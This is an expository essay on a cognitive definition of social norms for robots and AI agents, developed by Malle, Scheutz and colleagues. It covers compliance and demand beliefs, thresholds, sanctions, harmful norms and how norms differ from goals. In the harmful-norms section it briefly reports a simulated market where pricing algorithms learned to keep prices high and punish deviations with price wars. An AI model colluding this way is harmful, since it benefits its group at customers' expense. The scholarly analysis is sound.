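# A cognitive definition of social norms for artificial agents

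## The definition and the ideas it uses

A social norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a community follow and expect one another to follow, such as queuing at a counter or keeping quiet in a library. Sociologists, economists, philosophers and psychologists have studied norms without agreeing on what a norm is. Some take it to be a pattern in what people do, others a rule that a group enforces, and others something in the minds of the group's members. Starting in 2015, the psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and several co-authors developed a definition of this third kind. They wanted robots that could behave acceptably among people, so they asked what a single agent, human or artificial, must have in mind for an instruction to count as a norm for that agent.

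### A phone rings in a library

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) begins with someone's phone ringing in a library. The owner answers, whispers "hold on", walks out and takes the call outside in a normal voice. On their account, the situation has activated at least three norms in the owner's mind: you should answer when someone calls you, you must not talk on the phone in a library, and you may whisper there briefly. The first two norms conflict, and whispering lets the owner respect both.

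The owner has a *goal*, to speak to the caller. A goal is a state or action that an agent represents as something to bring about, and it does not include any belief about other people. The owner also has *beliefs*, things the owner takes to be true: that this room is a library, that the other readers are keeping quiet, and that a loud call would annoy them. The *community* is the group of people whose conduct and expectations are relevant to the norm, here the library's users and staff.

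The *context* is the type of situation the agent is in. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) include the room, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role. A reader at a desk and a librarian at the checkout counter are in the same building but arguably in different contexts.

The last idea is the *instruction*, a represented directive to do, or not do, a type of action in a type of context. It counts as an instruction even if nobody has ever spoken it. "Action" here includes omissions, mental acts and bringing about an outcome. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, write a norm as an operator (obligatory, forbidden or permissible) tied to a context C and applied to an action A. For example, yelling is forbidden in a library.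 The context matters because the same action can fall under different operators in different places. Talking is unacceptable in a place of worship but acceptable, perhaps even obligatory, when socialising at a bar.

The definition fits prescriptions (do this) and prohibitions (do not do this) much better than permissions, which are hard to describe as "instructions". The owner of the phone *may* whisper, but it makes little sense to demand that another person follow a permission.

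### Three conditions on one agent

The definition goes back to a conference paper by Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, which came out as a book chapter in 2017. In paraphrase, an agent represents an instruction as a norm when three things hold:

1. The agent represents an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a type of context.
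2. The agent believes that a sufficient number of people in the community in fact follow the instruction.
3. The agent believes that a sufficient number of people in the community expect one another to follow it.

The second condition is the *compliance belief*, and the third is the *expectation belief*. A *norm representation* consists of the instruction and the two beliefs, all held by one agent. The phone's owner has one if the owner represents the instruction not to talk on the phone in a library, believes that most readers take their calls outside, and believes that most of them expect this of each other.

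In *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, Voiklis and Malle give the same two beliefs. They write that people who represent an instruction as a norm, "as opposed to a goal or habit", "keenly take into account" that enough members of the community follow it, and that enough of them "expect and demand of each other" that they follow it.

"A sufficient number" is deliberately vague. The *sufficiency threshold*, the share of the community that counts as sufficient, is typically a majority but may vary with the type of norm and with the community.

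The word "expect" causes more trouble because it can mean either "predict" or "require". A librarian may predict that students will leave coffee cups on the tables and still require them not to. The third condition needs "expect" to mean "require". If it meant "predict", the third condition would add little to the second, under which the agent already believes that people follow the instruction. It would add only the agent's belief that people foresee this. Voiklis and Malle's "expect and demand" removes most of the doubt, and later wordings of the definition drop "expect" and keep "demand".

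All three conditions describe a single agent, and none requires the agent's beliefs to be true. Malle and his co-authors accepted that an agent can therefore hold an *illusory norm*, one that the community neither follows nor expects. The conditions also don't specify where a norm representation comes from, which psychologists dispute. Heyes (2023) describes a camp of "norm psychologists" who believe that the mental processes behind normative behaviour are specialised for it and genetically inherited. A definition meant to cover robots should not depend on whether they are right, because robots have no genes.

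### The same norm as a fact about a community

In 2019 Malle and colleagues gave a similar working definition. It defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a particular context, provided that enough members of the community actually follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. The one important difference is that this definition drops the word "believes", so both conditions concern the community itself.

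The first condition is the norm's *prevalence*, the share of the community that actually follows the instruction, regardless of what any one agent thinks. The second is *normative demand*, how strongly members require the action of one another. English expresses degrees of demand with phrases that range from "it is suggested" to "it is required" for prescriptions, and from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden" for prohibitions. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people distinguished such grades consistently and largely agreed about them.

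The definition about minds and the one about communities seem to have existed side by side for some time, rather than the second simply replacing the first in 2019. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) quotes the community wording, almost word for word, from a 2017 publication.

They are about different things, though. An observer could find out whether most library users take their calls outside by standing at the door and counting, and the count would be the same whatever the phone's owner believes. The owner's belief that most users do so is a fact about one mind, and it could change overnight without any other user behaving differently.

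Sarathy and colleagues give an example that shows how the community and cognitive definitions differ. Two learners watch people in a library. One concludes, after several observations, that talking is prohibited. The other sees a group of people talking at the checkout counter and concludes that talking is permitted. The levels of prevalence and demand in the library are the same for both learners, but they form different representations of the norm. We can use the community definition to judge which learner is right, but we need the cognitive definition to predict which one will start chatting.

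The 2019 paper connects the two levels. A norm exists when people in the community meet both conditions. An agent has a norm representation when it "knows" both conditions, and it shows *norm compliance* when it also tries to follow the instruction *because* of those conditions. This excludes much behaviour that looks compliant from outside. For example, a reader who stays silent because of a sore throat acts in line with the library's norm but doesn't comply with it.

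"Knows" is an odd choice of verb because nobody can know something false. On a strict reading, a person who is wrong about the library has no norm representation, whereas under the three conditions above the same person has a complete one. I doubt that the word is meant so strictly, since the same paper describes a person's estimate of a norm's prevalence as a belief that is "not necessarily accurate". The looser reading is also more useful for predicting behaviour, because people act on mistaken beliefs just as they do on correct ones.

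Neither version of the definition includes punishment. Violations often bring criticism or worse, but Malle and colleagues point out that a community could uphold a norm without ever having needed a sanction, and it would still be a norm. By contrast, *NormGym* (2026), a test in which an AI newcomer must work out the hidden norm of a simulated community, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions.

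Two years later, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) reworded the community version again in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*. They added "in a given community" to the definition and put demand before compliance. The order makes no logical difference because both conditions must still hold. Naming the community helps because a person belongs to several, and an instruction can be a norm in one but not in another. It also means that an agent has to keep track of the community. They list the relevant community, the type of norm, the action and the context conditions among the features that a norm representation must code for.

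Malle and Robbins do not change the definition again in *Modern Moral Psychology*, the survey of the field that opens a 2025 handbook of moral psychology. They write more generally of norms and values as a community's moral standards, and of moral decisions as responsive to "what the community thinks and does". The handbook's chapter on norms, Andrighetto and Vriens's *Norms* (2025), focuses on people's sensitivity to the norm-relevant beliefs and attitudes of other community members, an idea broadly similar to the two beliefs in the 2017 chapter.

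### What people do and what people approve of

The pairing of compliance with demand predates all of this work. Around 1990, the social psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues separated *descriptive* norms, which concern what people do, from *injunctive* norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) also use a library to explain the difference. The descriptive norm is that most people speak quietly there, and the injunctive norm is the belief that most people approve of speaking quietly. Both kinds can influence behaviour, for better or worse, and Deutchman and colleagues cite research on hotel guests reusing towels, on gambling and on college drinking. The two kinds usually agree, since people mostly approve of what is commonly done, but they can differ.

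The library example also shows how easily the individual and community levels get mixed up. Its descriptive norm is a fact about how people speak in the library, but its injunctive norm is somebody's belief about approval. The three conditions in the 2017 chapter place both norms in the individual's mind, while the 2019 wording places both in the community.

Malle and his co-authors also changed the older scheme in two ways. First, they replaced approval with demand, which is a stronger attitude. Most of us approve when a stranger gives up a seat for a tired commuter, but far fewer would demand it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri had already moved in this direction. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), she holds that a social norm depends on what a person expects others to do and on what the person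 believes others think one *ought* to do.

The second change was that Malle and his co-authors required both elements at once, whereas in Cialdini's scheme a behaviour can fall under one of the two kinds of norm without the other. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* rejects this requirement as an "optimal world assumption". People can demand that others refrain from something while doing it themselves, and a system that reads about human norms needs a way to record that. The paper therefore represents a norm as a frame with four slots (behaviour, context, permissibility and prevalence), and the last two can conflict.

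This objection seems fair to me, and Malle and colleagues give it some support. They note that when a community's norms are changing, strong demand sometimes persists while prevalence declines. At some point the number of followers must drop below the sufficiency threshold, and the instruction then stops being a norm by their definition even though people still insist on it. Defining the conditions as beliefs of the agent does not avoid the problem, because an agent who correctly believes that everyone demands compliance but hardly anyone complies lacks the required belief that enough people comply. How serious the problem is depends on where the threshold lies.

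### Why a robot designer needs the version inside the agent

Sociology and experimental economics had used norms to explain why people cooperate even when self-interest gives them reason not to. Malle and colleagues argue that this work treats norms as "an external force that constrains human action", and that nobody had explained how such a force operates in a mind or a computer. This criticism applies to some disciplines more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* contrasts accounts that explain norms by their functions in society with a philosophical tradition that treats norms as products of individuals' interactions. Researchers on multi-agent systems had also discussed some of the same requirements, though typically, according to the 2019 paper, from a more behavioural and collective perspective.

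People standing behind a bookshelf in a library keep their voices down even when no one else is near, as Malle and colleagues observe in their 2021 paper. If the norm still guides their behavior when no one is there to frown at them or praise them, it must do so through something inside them, and a robot would need a counterpart of it.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, paid for part of this work and described the problem in similar terms. DARPA's *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017) retells the story of the ringing phone and remarks that an AI phone-answering system of the time would not have shown the same tact on its own. The agency's programme manager, Reza Ghanadan, said norms were hard for a machine because there seem to be an enormous number of them, only a few apply in any one situation, they can conflict, and people keep revising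 them. He said a social robot would eventually have to learn and apply the norms "that people in a given society expect one another to obey", which is very nearly the third condition.

The 2019 paper proposes that a robot store a norm's context, action and type, along with estimates of how many people obey the norm and how strongly they demand it. The designer supplies a starting estimate of how many people obey, and the robot corrects it by watching people and asking them. The estimate of how strongly people demand the norm draws partly on different evidence, such as how forcefully they warn each other and how sharply they react to a violation. A robot that stored only a list of rules, such as being quiet in a library, could not record either kind of evidence or distinguish a rule that everyone insists on from one that the community gave up years ago.

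## What each condition contributes

A robot that stored only a list of library rules would have the instruction but neither of the beliefs about other people. Each of the three conditions can hold or fail, so this is one of eight possible combinations. The table covers all eight for the library user whose phone rings, where the instruction is "do not talk on the phone in a library".

| Represents the instruction | Believes enough people follow it | Believes enough people demand it | What the agent has | How it looks in the library |
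|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A norm representation | The reader takes the call outside, believing that most people do and that they require it of one another |
| Yes | Yes | No | A shared habit | The reader goes outside like everyone else but thinks nobody would mind a call at the desk |
| Yes | No | Yes | A demand that nobody meets | The reader thinks that everyone complains about phone calls and nearly everyone makes them |
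| Yes | No | No | A private rule | The reader goes outside on principle and believes that nobody else does or cares |
| No | Yes | Yes | Knowledge of other people's norm | A visiting sociologist notes the custom and does not apply it to her own calls |
| No | Yes | No | An observed regularity | The reader notices that people make calls outside and puts it down to poor reception indoors |
| No | No | Yes | Knowledge of a complaint | The reader has heard users call for a ban on phones, sees them all talking, and shrugs |
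| No | No | No | Nothing | The reader has never given phone calls in libraries a thought |

The bottom four rows are harder to make sense of than the top four, because someone who believes that people follow an instruction is already thinking of that instruction and so seems unable to lack it. Representing an instruction must therefore mean treating it as a directive to act on. The sociologist can state the library's rule, but only as a fact about the people she studies. In the submitted draft of their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues write that "instruction" sometimes refers to one person literally instructing another and sometimes to a self-instruction that motivates a person to act. The sociologist has no self-instruction, and neither would a robot that kept a database of local customs with no connection to the software that plans its actions.

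Self-instruction also explains how a private rule can be an instruction even though nobody else has issued it. A reader may keep a private rule more faithfully than most people keep norms, and wouldn't have a reason to reconsider it just because everyone else started taking calls at their desks. A reader with a norm representation would lose the compliance belief on noticing that change.

Without the expectation belief, an agent has only a shared habit, and so has no grounds to fear a complaint after a lapse or to complain when someone else lapses. The two beliefs also rest on different evidence. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* gives the example of a child who sees her sister share a toy and then hears their mother's praise. The sharing is evidence of what people do, and the praise is evidence of what they approve of.

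The compliance belief is the hardest condition to justify, since people can demand something that hardly anyone does. One of Malle's own summaries, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, leaves it out, describing norms as instructions "guided by the belief that the community demands one to act that way".

The best reason for keeping the compliance belief as a condition is that a demand everyone ignores is a poor guide to behaviour. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a person's first visit to a library, where someone is eating in an armchair despite a sign that forbids food. One person eating gives the visitor little reason to doubt the rule. If half the room were eating, the visitor might well conclude that the sign was out of date and start eating too. A more cautious visitor would still not eat, because the demand is enough for that person. The compliance belief seems to strengthen a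 norm's influence on people without always being necessary for it.

The table treats each belief as present or absent, but real beliefs come in degrees. Sarathy and colleagues give each norm in an imaginary agent's library an interval between 0 and 1. The interval's position shows how strongly the evidence supports the norm, and a wider interval means there is less evidence. "Yelling is forbidden" gets 0.9 to 1, and "talking is forbidden" 0.3 to 0.6. An agent this unsure about talking falls somewhere between the table's rows.

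### Beliefs and facts

All eight rows describe what is in the agent's mind. The library's users may or may not really follow the instruction and demand it, so combining the agent's mental state with the users' actual behavior gives four cases.

| | The community follows and demands it | The community does neither |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a norm representation | Correctly perceived norm | Illusory norm |
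| The agent has no norm representation | Missed norm | No norm |

The grid is coarse. A community can meet one of its two conditions and fail the other, so it has four possible states. The agent has eight, which gives 32 combinations.

Suppose a library turns its ground floor into a space for group work over the summer. A reader who comes back in September whispers and hurries outside when the phone rings, although the other users talk freely and do not mind phone calls. Malle and his co-authors still consider this reader to be following a perceived norm, because the reader's beliefs, not the other users' actual behavior, predict the whispering.

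That is a good argument for prediction. But an illusory norm causes more trouble when others learn from the person who holds it. A robot that watched the reader that afternoon would count one more user who keeps quiet, and the reader's mistake would raise its estimate of how common the norm is.

Such mistaken beliefs can also become true. The account of Bicchieri's theory in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* describes the expectations behind norms as interdependent and self-fulfilling. If most of the returning readers make the same error, most of them will whisper, and by October the compliance belief will be correct. The demand may still be missing if each reader keeps quiet for the sake of others who do not mind noise. Every reader would then have a complete norm representation, but there would be no norm by the 2019 community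 definition. Psychologists have studied misperceptions of this kind in real groups.

A prohibition is easier for newcomers to miss when more people comply with it. Malle and colleagues point out that when people comply with a prohibition, there is typically no behaviour to observe. A newcomer to a silent library sees people reading, but cannot tell from this whether phone calls are forbidden or just not happening at the moment. A scolding would show that they are forbidden, but people express disapproval less often where most of them comply.

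### If "expect" meant "predict"

Whether the definition distinguishes a norm from a shared habit depends on what "expect" means in the 2017 wording. Suppose most people in the library hang their coats on the backs of their chairs, and a visitor makes a point of doing the same. The visitor believes that most people do this and, since everyone can see the chairs, that most people predict others will do it too. If "expect" means "predict", all three conditions hold and hanging coats on chairs is a norm, even though nobody would object to a coat on the floor.

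The belief that people comply and the belief that they predict one another's compliance can differ only where people cannot see what others do. For example, most borrowers might wipe their books clean before returning them, while each assumes that nobody else does. Someone who knew this would hold the first belief but not the second. Such cases keep the "predict" reading from being wholly redundant, but they have little to do with what makes a norm binding. If "expect" means "demand", the definition excludes the coats example.

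The workshop proceedings distinguish the two senses of "expect" as *empirical* and *normative* expectations. The preposition can also mark the difference, because expecting something *of* a person normally means requiring it. Deutchman and colleagues use the word in this stronger sense when they describe an injunctive norm as what people "approve of and expect".

In 2019 Malle and colleagues defined norms by demand, but a few paragraphs later they still used the older word "expect", explaining that getting in line for coffee is a norm because people would expect it of each other. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) reuses the example but describes the queue as something people "do and demand of each other".

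"Demand" removes the ambiguity, but it is also a stricter condition. In one of Malle's studies of norm strength, participants ranked 23 words by how strongly each one prescribes an action. "Expected" came just above "called for", and "demanded" came five places higher. If the definition uses "demand" in its ordinary sense, mild norms such as holding a door for the next person might not qualify. In their 2020 wording, Malle and colleagues address this by specifying that people demand compliance "to a certain degree".

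### How many people are enough

Suppose a library has 100 regular users. Sixty of them take their phone calls outside, and 30 demand that others do so. If the sufficiency threshold is a simple majority, compliance meets it but demand does not, so the library has a shared habit that a minority would like to enforce. If the threshold is 25 per cent, both meet it and the library has a norm. Two readers who know the exact figures could disagree about whether there is a norm only because they apply different thresholds.

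The definition doesn't require the same threshold for both conditions, or require the people who comply to be the people who demand compliance. The 30 who insist on calls outside could all be among the 40 who take calls at their desks. Requiring a majority for both conditions rules out a case like this, where everyone who makes the demand violates it. If 51 of 100 users comply and 51 demand compliance, at least two must do both. This is a modest argument for majority thresholds, and the definition itself provides no other.

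Other researchers have not settled on a figure either. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports that studies of multi-agent systems, which simulate groups of software agents, treat a norm as having emerged once a set share of the agents adopt a behaviour. That share ranges from 35 to 100 per cent. The phone rule would count as a norm at the low end of this range but not at the high end. The 30 per cent who demand it would not affect the result, because these thresholds concern only adoption. The sanction-based definition in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) requires a "large enough fraction" of the population to classify behaviour in mutually coherent ways, but does not give a number.

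Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most members of a community comply with a genuine norm. They also reported prevalence rates of 21 to 94 per cent for the eight norms that people stated most often for everyday scenes. These rates measure how many participants thought of a norm, so they are a poor estimate of how many people obey it. A designer who used them to judge whether a majority complies could reject genuine norms.

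The formal version that Malle and colleagues gave in 2020 has no threshold. It writes a norm as a list of five items: a community, a context, an action, an operator whose force records the normative demand, and a prevalence. A robot can record the library's 60 per cent in this format without deciding whether it is enough. The 30 per cent fits less well. If the force is an average over the community, it could be the same whether 30 users object fiercely or 90 object mildly, although someone who answered a phone would have a quite different experience in each case.

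A robot also cannot safely infer demand from compliance. In 2019 Malle and colleagues suggested, as a first approximation, treating demand as a linear function of prevalence and other factors such as the severity of the consequences. They also noted that many people may follow a norm that is only modestly demanded if they benefit considerably from conforming. The library could be such a case if phone reception is better outside.

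### Whose norm it is

The 60 per cent also depends on whom we count. If we include 100 tourists who take calls wherever they are standing, compliance falls to 30 per cent, even though the regular users behave as before.

Whether a norm exists can depend on the choice of community. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data from over 300 Indian villages on sharecropping, in which a labourer and a landowner divide the harvest. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even those with similar soil and rainfall. Any villager could have named the proper share, but a researcher who pooled the villages might find no division that most people followed.

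Sarathy and colleagues let a learner give more weight to some sources of evidence, for instance because they are more reliable. A newcomer could therefore trust a librarian more than a tourist. But neither the weighting nor the definition determines whether the tourist belongs to the community.

Roles cause a further difficulty. Malle and colleagues warn that an agent that learned only by watching a classroom would infer that the teacher violates norms, because the teacher does things that the students do not. The obvious fix is to include the role in the context, so that the instruction becomes "students raise a hand before speaking" and the teacher no longer violates it. In the experiments that Malle and colleagues describe in 2020, the context is likewise a pictured scene in which a person has a particular role, such as a waitress in a restaurant.

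This solves the problem for compliance but not for demand. In a class of 30 students, all 30 may raise their hands while only the teacher insists on it. The share of the community that demands the action is then zero if the community is the students, and one in 31 if it includes the teacher. Both figures fall below any plausible threshold, yet raising a hand is one of the clearest norms in a school. Students often resent a classmate who shouts out answers, and parents and other staff often stand behind the teacher, so more people may demand the action than this count includes. But a norm that one person in authority upholds should qualify without their support, and the phrase "demand of each other" fits norms among equals better.

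### Existing, representing and complying

The 2019 paper's three claims (that a norm exists, that an agent represents it and that an agent complies with it) each need their own evidence. An observer has to watch and question the library's users to find out whether the norm exists, and question the reader to find out whether the reader represents it. Compliance is harder to establish, because a reader who walks outside with a ringing phone may only want privacy. The observer needs to know whether the reader would still go outside after they stopped believing that other people do so and insist on it. Even this test can mislead, because a reader who both wants privacy and respects the norm would go outside either way.

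An agent can represent a norm and still break it, as when the reader takes the call at the desk and grimaces apologetically at the neighbours. Compliance doesn't require success. Malle and colleagues write that the agent "tries to" follow the instruction, so a reader who fumbles for the mute button while the phone keeps ringing is complying.

The standard is also strict in requiring both beliefs to be among the agent's reasons. A reader who goes outside only because people insist on it, and who does not care whether anyone else goes, does not meet the standard. Neither does a reader who has kept quiet in libraries for forty years and now does so from conviction, whatever others do or want. Excluding the second reader is odd, since most people would consider that reader a model of someone who keeps the norm. Perhaps it would be enough to require that the two beliefs originally led the reader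 to keep quiet, though an observer would find that even harder to check.

The difference between complying with a norm and merely behaving in line with it matters in practice for robot designers. Malle and colleagues objected in 2019 that most learning algorithms of the time learned only to match patterns in human behaviour or to avoid human sanctions. An agent trained this way could not express what it had learned, except that some action was "best" in the context, and could not recognise when two norms were in conflict. The phone's owner, who whispers "hold on" and leaves, has recognised such a conflict.

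### Norms without sanctions

One reason to leave sanctions out of the definition is that a community might never need them. Malle and colleagues' remarks on how people learn norms supply another. They observe that nobody gets praise for standing in line and that disapproval is less frequent where compliance is high. If a norm required actual rewards and punishments, it would weaken as compliance rose and disappear once everyone complied.

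A defender of sanctions can answer that it is enough for users to be ready to object if somebody takes a call. This is a better position, but demand may already include that readiness. If a library's users all said, when asked, that people must make their calls outside, but never even glanced up when someone took a call at a desk, it would be hard to believe that they demanded anything. If demanding an action involves being ready to react when it does not happen, and if criticism is a sanction, as it is in Malle and colleagues' list, then their definition already includes potential sanctions, though it does not require that anyone has ever carried one out.

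Demand and sanctions still differ. A library user can put up a sign, or ask a newcomer to silence a phone, before anybody has done anything wrong. Conversely, one irritable librarian may scold everyone who whispers, although nobody else minds.

Anagnou and Salge, by contrast, require that members of a group maintain a behaviour by rewarding or punishing one another. They propose testing this by removing the members' means of doing so and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. However, a behaviour that survives because people have internalised it still counts as a norm if the same community maintained it socially in the past. Anagnou and Salge therefore differ from Malle and colleagues only on instructions that a community has followed and demanded without ever rewarding or punishing anyone. Malle and colleagues call such a norm "entirely conceivable" but give no example. Real examples are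 probably scarce, since Anagnou and Salge count praise and inclusion as rewards.

Sanctions help a learner whichever side is right. In *NormGym*, a newcomer who watches members comply can only narrow down what the hidden norm might be, while sanctions are direct evidence of what the community treats as impermissible.

### Harmful norms

A library in a segregated town might require Black readers to use a separate room. Most of the white residents follow this rule and demand it of one another, and a newly hired librarian knows that they do. If the community consists of the residents who uphold the rule, the rule meets every condition for a social norm. A definition that puts this rule in the same category as keeping quiet may seem mistaken, especially if engineers mean to use it to design robots.

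The definition describes norms without justifying them, so a bad rule can be a norm. The librarian's expectation belief is about what the residents demand, not whether they are right to demand it, so she can have a complete norm representation and still hate the norm. Historians also need a concept that includes bad rules to explain why people who privately disliked segregation went along with it.

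This defends the definition better than it defends the plan to build norm-following robots. In 2020, Malle and colleagues introduced norms as rules that people are expected to follow "for the benefit of the community as a whole", but their working definition doesn't mention benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to connect norms to benefit. Edna Ullmann-Margalit used game theory to show that norms can help a group escape situations where self-interested choices leave everyone worse off than they could be.

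Even then, the norm may benefit only the group that has it. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulated market in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish deviations with temporary price wars. Shopkeepers with such a norm would solve their own problem at their customers' expense.

Consulting more people only partly solves the problem. A majority can impose demands that a minority never accepted, and in the segregated town, the residents with the most reason to object may not count as members of the community. Private interviews might reveal that most people would gladly drop a norm, but people who hide their dislike from their neighbours may hide it from a robot's designers too. A robot that follows the norm also gives everyone who sees it another reason to believe that people comply.

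In 2019 Malle and colleagues recommended giving a robot a starting set of legal, moral and social norms identified by researchers, then letting it learn from the people around it. They accepted that some of those people would be bad teachers and trusted the rest of the community to make up for them. This is reasonable when the bad teachers are a few pranksters, but in the segregated town most of the teachers are bad. The designers would then need a standard for judging norms, which no definition of a norm can provide.

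## How a norm differs from a goal

Malle and colleagues (2019) used two common café practices, queuing to order and putting milk in coffee, to separate norms from other things that guide action. Queuing is a norm because customers demand it of one another. Taking milk would be only a widespread preference even if every customer did it, because they don't demand it of anyone.

The contrast describes the community as a whole, and individual customers can take the same action because of either a goal or a norm. One customer takes milk because she likes it. Another dislikes milk but takes it because he wrongly believes that nearly everyone does and that they insist on it, so he has an illusory norm. Someone else may stand in line only because she is in no hurry.

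People's behavior gives some clues about whether they are following a norm or pursuing a goal. Malle and colleagues point out that on a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the queue reflects a norm. People wait in much the same way, whereas they eat in all sorts of ways. They also wait even though everybody would rather order on arrival. Neither clue is decisive, since people walk upright in much the same way because of their anatomy, and a runner puts up with very sore legs for a purely personal goal. It helps to ask people what they want to do as well as what they should do. They seem to grasp the difference, since *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) found support for the idea that people understand norms as constraints that agents share and preferences as particular to each individual.

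In a chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2013) call the regular behaviour of a lone individual a habit rather than a norm, because norms regulate dealings between an individual and a society. For example, a customer who always orders at the left-hand till has a habit.

Values are harder to separate from norms than goals are. Malle and colleagues write that values such as fairness, freedom and dignity typically govern a larger class of actions across more contexts, whereas a norm is an instruction for a particular context. Voiklis and Malle, however, put values in the same hierarchy as moral norms and describe them as its most abstract instructions, which makes the difference one of generality. But a person can value fairness without any view about how many others do, and in that respect a value is more like a goal.

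### Changing only the beliefs about others

Unlike a goal, a norm representation includes two beliefs about other people. One can therefore test whether an agent represents an instruction as a norm or a goal by changing only what the agent believes about other people. The agent should keep following the instruction if it is a goal, but not if it is a norm.

Suppose that jumping the queue is worth 3 to a customer because it saves time. She follows norms, so waiting is worth 5 to her if she believes that more than half of people queue and that more than half demand it. Otherwise, waiting is worth nothing to her. A second customer has a fixed goal of orderliness, so waiting is worth 5 to him whatever anyone else does.

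At first both customers believe that 90 per cent of people queue and that most people demand it. Both wait, because waiting is worth 5 to them and jumping the queue is worth 3. Then they come to believe that only 20 per cent queue. The norm-follower no longer has the compliance belief, so waiting is now worth 0 to her and she jumps the queue. Waiting is still worth 5 to the orderly customer, so he waits.

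This one change would not identify every kind of customer. An imitator, whose goal is to do what most people do, would also start jumping. Someone who only wants to avoid complaints would keep waiting as long as people kept complaining. Changing the two beliefs separately tells all four kinds of customer apart.

| Customer | Believes 90% queue and most demand it | Believes 20% queue and most demand it | Believes 90% queue and few demand it |
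|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-follower | Waits | Jumps | Jumps |
| Fixed goal of orderliness | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Imitator | Waits | Jumps | Waits |
| Complaint-avoider | Waits | Waits | Jumps |

People often have more than one reason to act. Suppose orderliness is worth 4 to a customer in its own right and the norm adds another 5. She values waiting at 9 while she holds both beliefs and at 4 after losing them. If jumping the queue is worth only 3, she waits either way, so in the test she looks like someone with a goal and no norm. The difference would show under a bigger temptation. If she is about to miss a train and jumping is worth 6, she waits only if she still holds the beliefs.

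A second problem is that beliefs about others also affect what an action can achieve. A driver who learns that everyone else has switched to driving on the left will switch too, even if her only goal is to avoid a crash. The orderly customer might give up waiting if four in five people were pushing past him, because standing still would no longer produce any order. He would still want order, but he might pursue it differently, such as by asking people to form a line. The test therefore has to cover what the agent is trying to bring about as well as what it does.

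Habits can also look like goals in this test, since a person acting from habit may not consult any beliefs about others. Making the coffee free and instant at every till can separate the two. A customer with a goal would then have no reason to walk to the left-hand till, but a customer with a habit may keep going there for weeks.

### How norms create and stop goals

Although norms are not goals, an agent that follows norms must turn them into goals, or it would never act on them. In 2019, Malle and colleagues proposed a rule for each type of norm. Prescriptions create goals, and normative demand sets the priority of each goal. Permissions affirm goals that the agent already has. Prohibitions stop the agent from pursuing a goal if doing so involves any forbidden action or consequence.

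Suppose an office robot has the goal of fetching a coffee. A prescription to queue gives it a new goal, to stand at the back of the line, and this goal has high priority because people strongly demand it. The robot also has the goal of taking a paper lid, and a permission to take lids leaves that goal in place. The robot's quickest way to get the coffee is to reach over the counter, but a prohibition on doing so halts that plan.

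Ideally, the robot would compare every plan with every prohibition before acting, but Malle and colleagues warn of a "computational explosion". With 10 options at each of five steps, the robot has 100,000 possible plans, and checking each against 200 prohibitions takes 20 million comparisons. They suggest limiting the contexts in which the robot works and guiding it mainly by the prescriptions for its current context. If a goal matches no prescription, the robot can ask whether to go ahead. This suits a machine with a narrow job, but a person who worked this way would have to ask constantly, because most of what people want to do is not a duty.

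A goal that comes from a norm also has to stay linked to it. If the robot stored "stand at the back of the line" without the reason for it, it would keep queuing after the norm had disappeared, like the orderly customer. A similar problem arises if demand alone sets the priority. Where only 20 per cent of people queue but everyone still insists on it, the instruction is no longer a norm by the definition, yet the robot would keep pursuing it with a high priority.

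Under the rule for prohibitions, a robot always halts and so cannot break one. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that a norm exists only where violation is possible, so a hardwired inability to act is not a norm. Malle and colleagues do allow violations when norms conflict. The robot should then break the norm with the weaker demand, so their prohibitions cannot be absolute in practice.

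### From recognising a norm to forming an intention

Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte and Giulia Andrighetto, cognitive scientists in Rome, worked out in more detail how a norm leads to action. Castelfranchi starts by distinguishing duties from desires. He treats duties as goals that a person adopts from someone else, and he thinks the usual models of agents, built from beliefs, desires and intentions, have no proper place for them.

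He calls the importing *goal-adoption*. Agent x adopts a goal p from agent y when x believes that y has the goal p and comes to have it too, just because of that belief. In his notation, slightly tidied:

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

An "R-Goal" is a goal that x holds relative to a belief, in this case that y has the goal p. Castelfranchi describes this as wanting something "since and until" the other person wants it. An adopted goal therefore disappears when x loses that belief, which is what should happen to a norm in the change-of-belief test.

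Castelfranchi admits in a footnote that the formula also covers imitation. If y wants the last croissant, an imitator wants to eat it herself, whereas someone who has adopted y's goal wants y to have it. He therefore suggests replacing x's goal of p with x's goal that y obtain p.

Norms usually address a whole class of people, so he adds a general version. A newcomer to the café believes that there is a goal for every customer to queue and that she is a customer, so she derives a goal to queue herself. Having adopted the general goal, she also comes to want other customers to queue. This offers an explanation of normative demand, which the definition by Malle and colleagues includes but does not explain. A personal preference, such as liking milk in one's drink, gives no comparable reason to care what others do.

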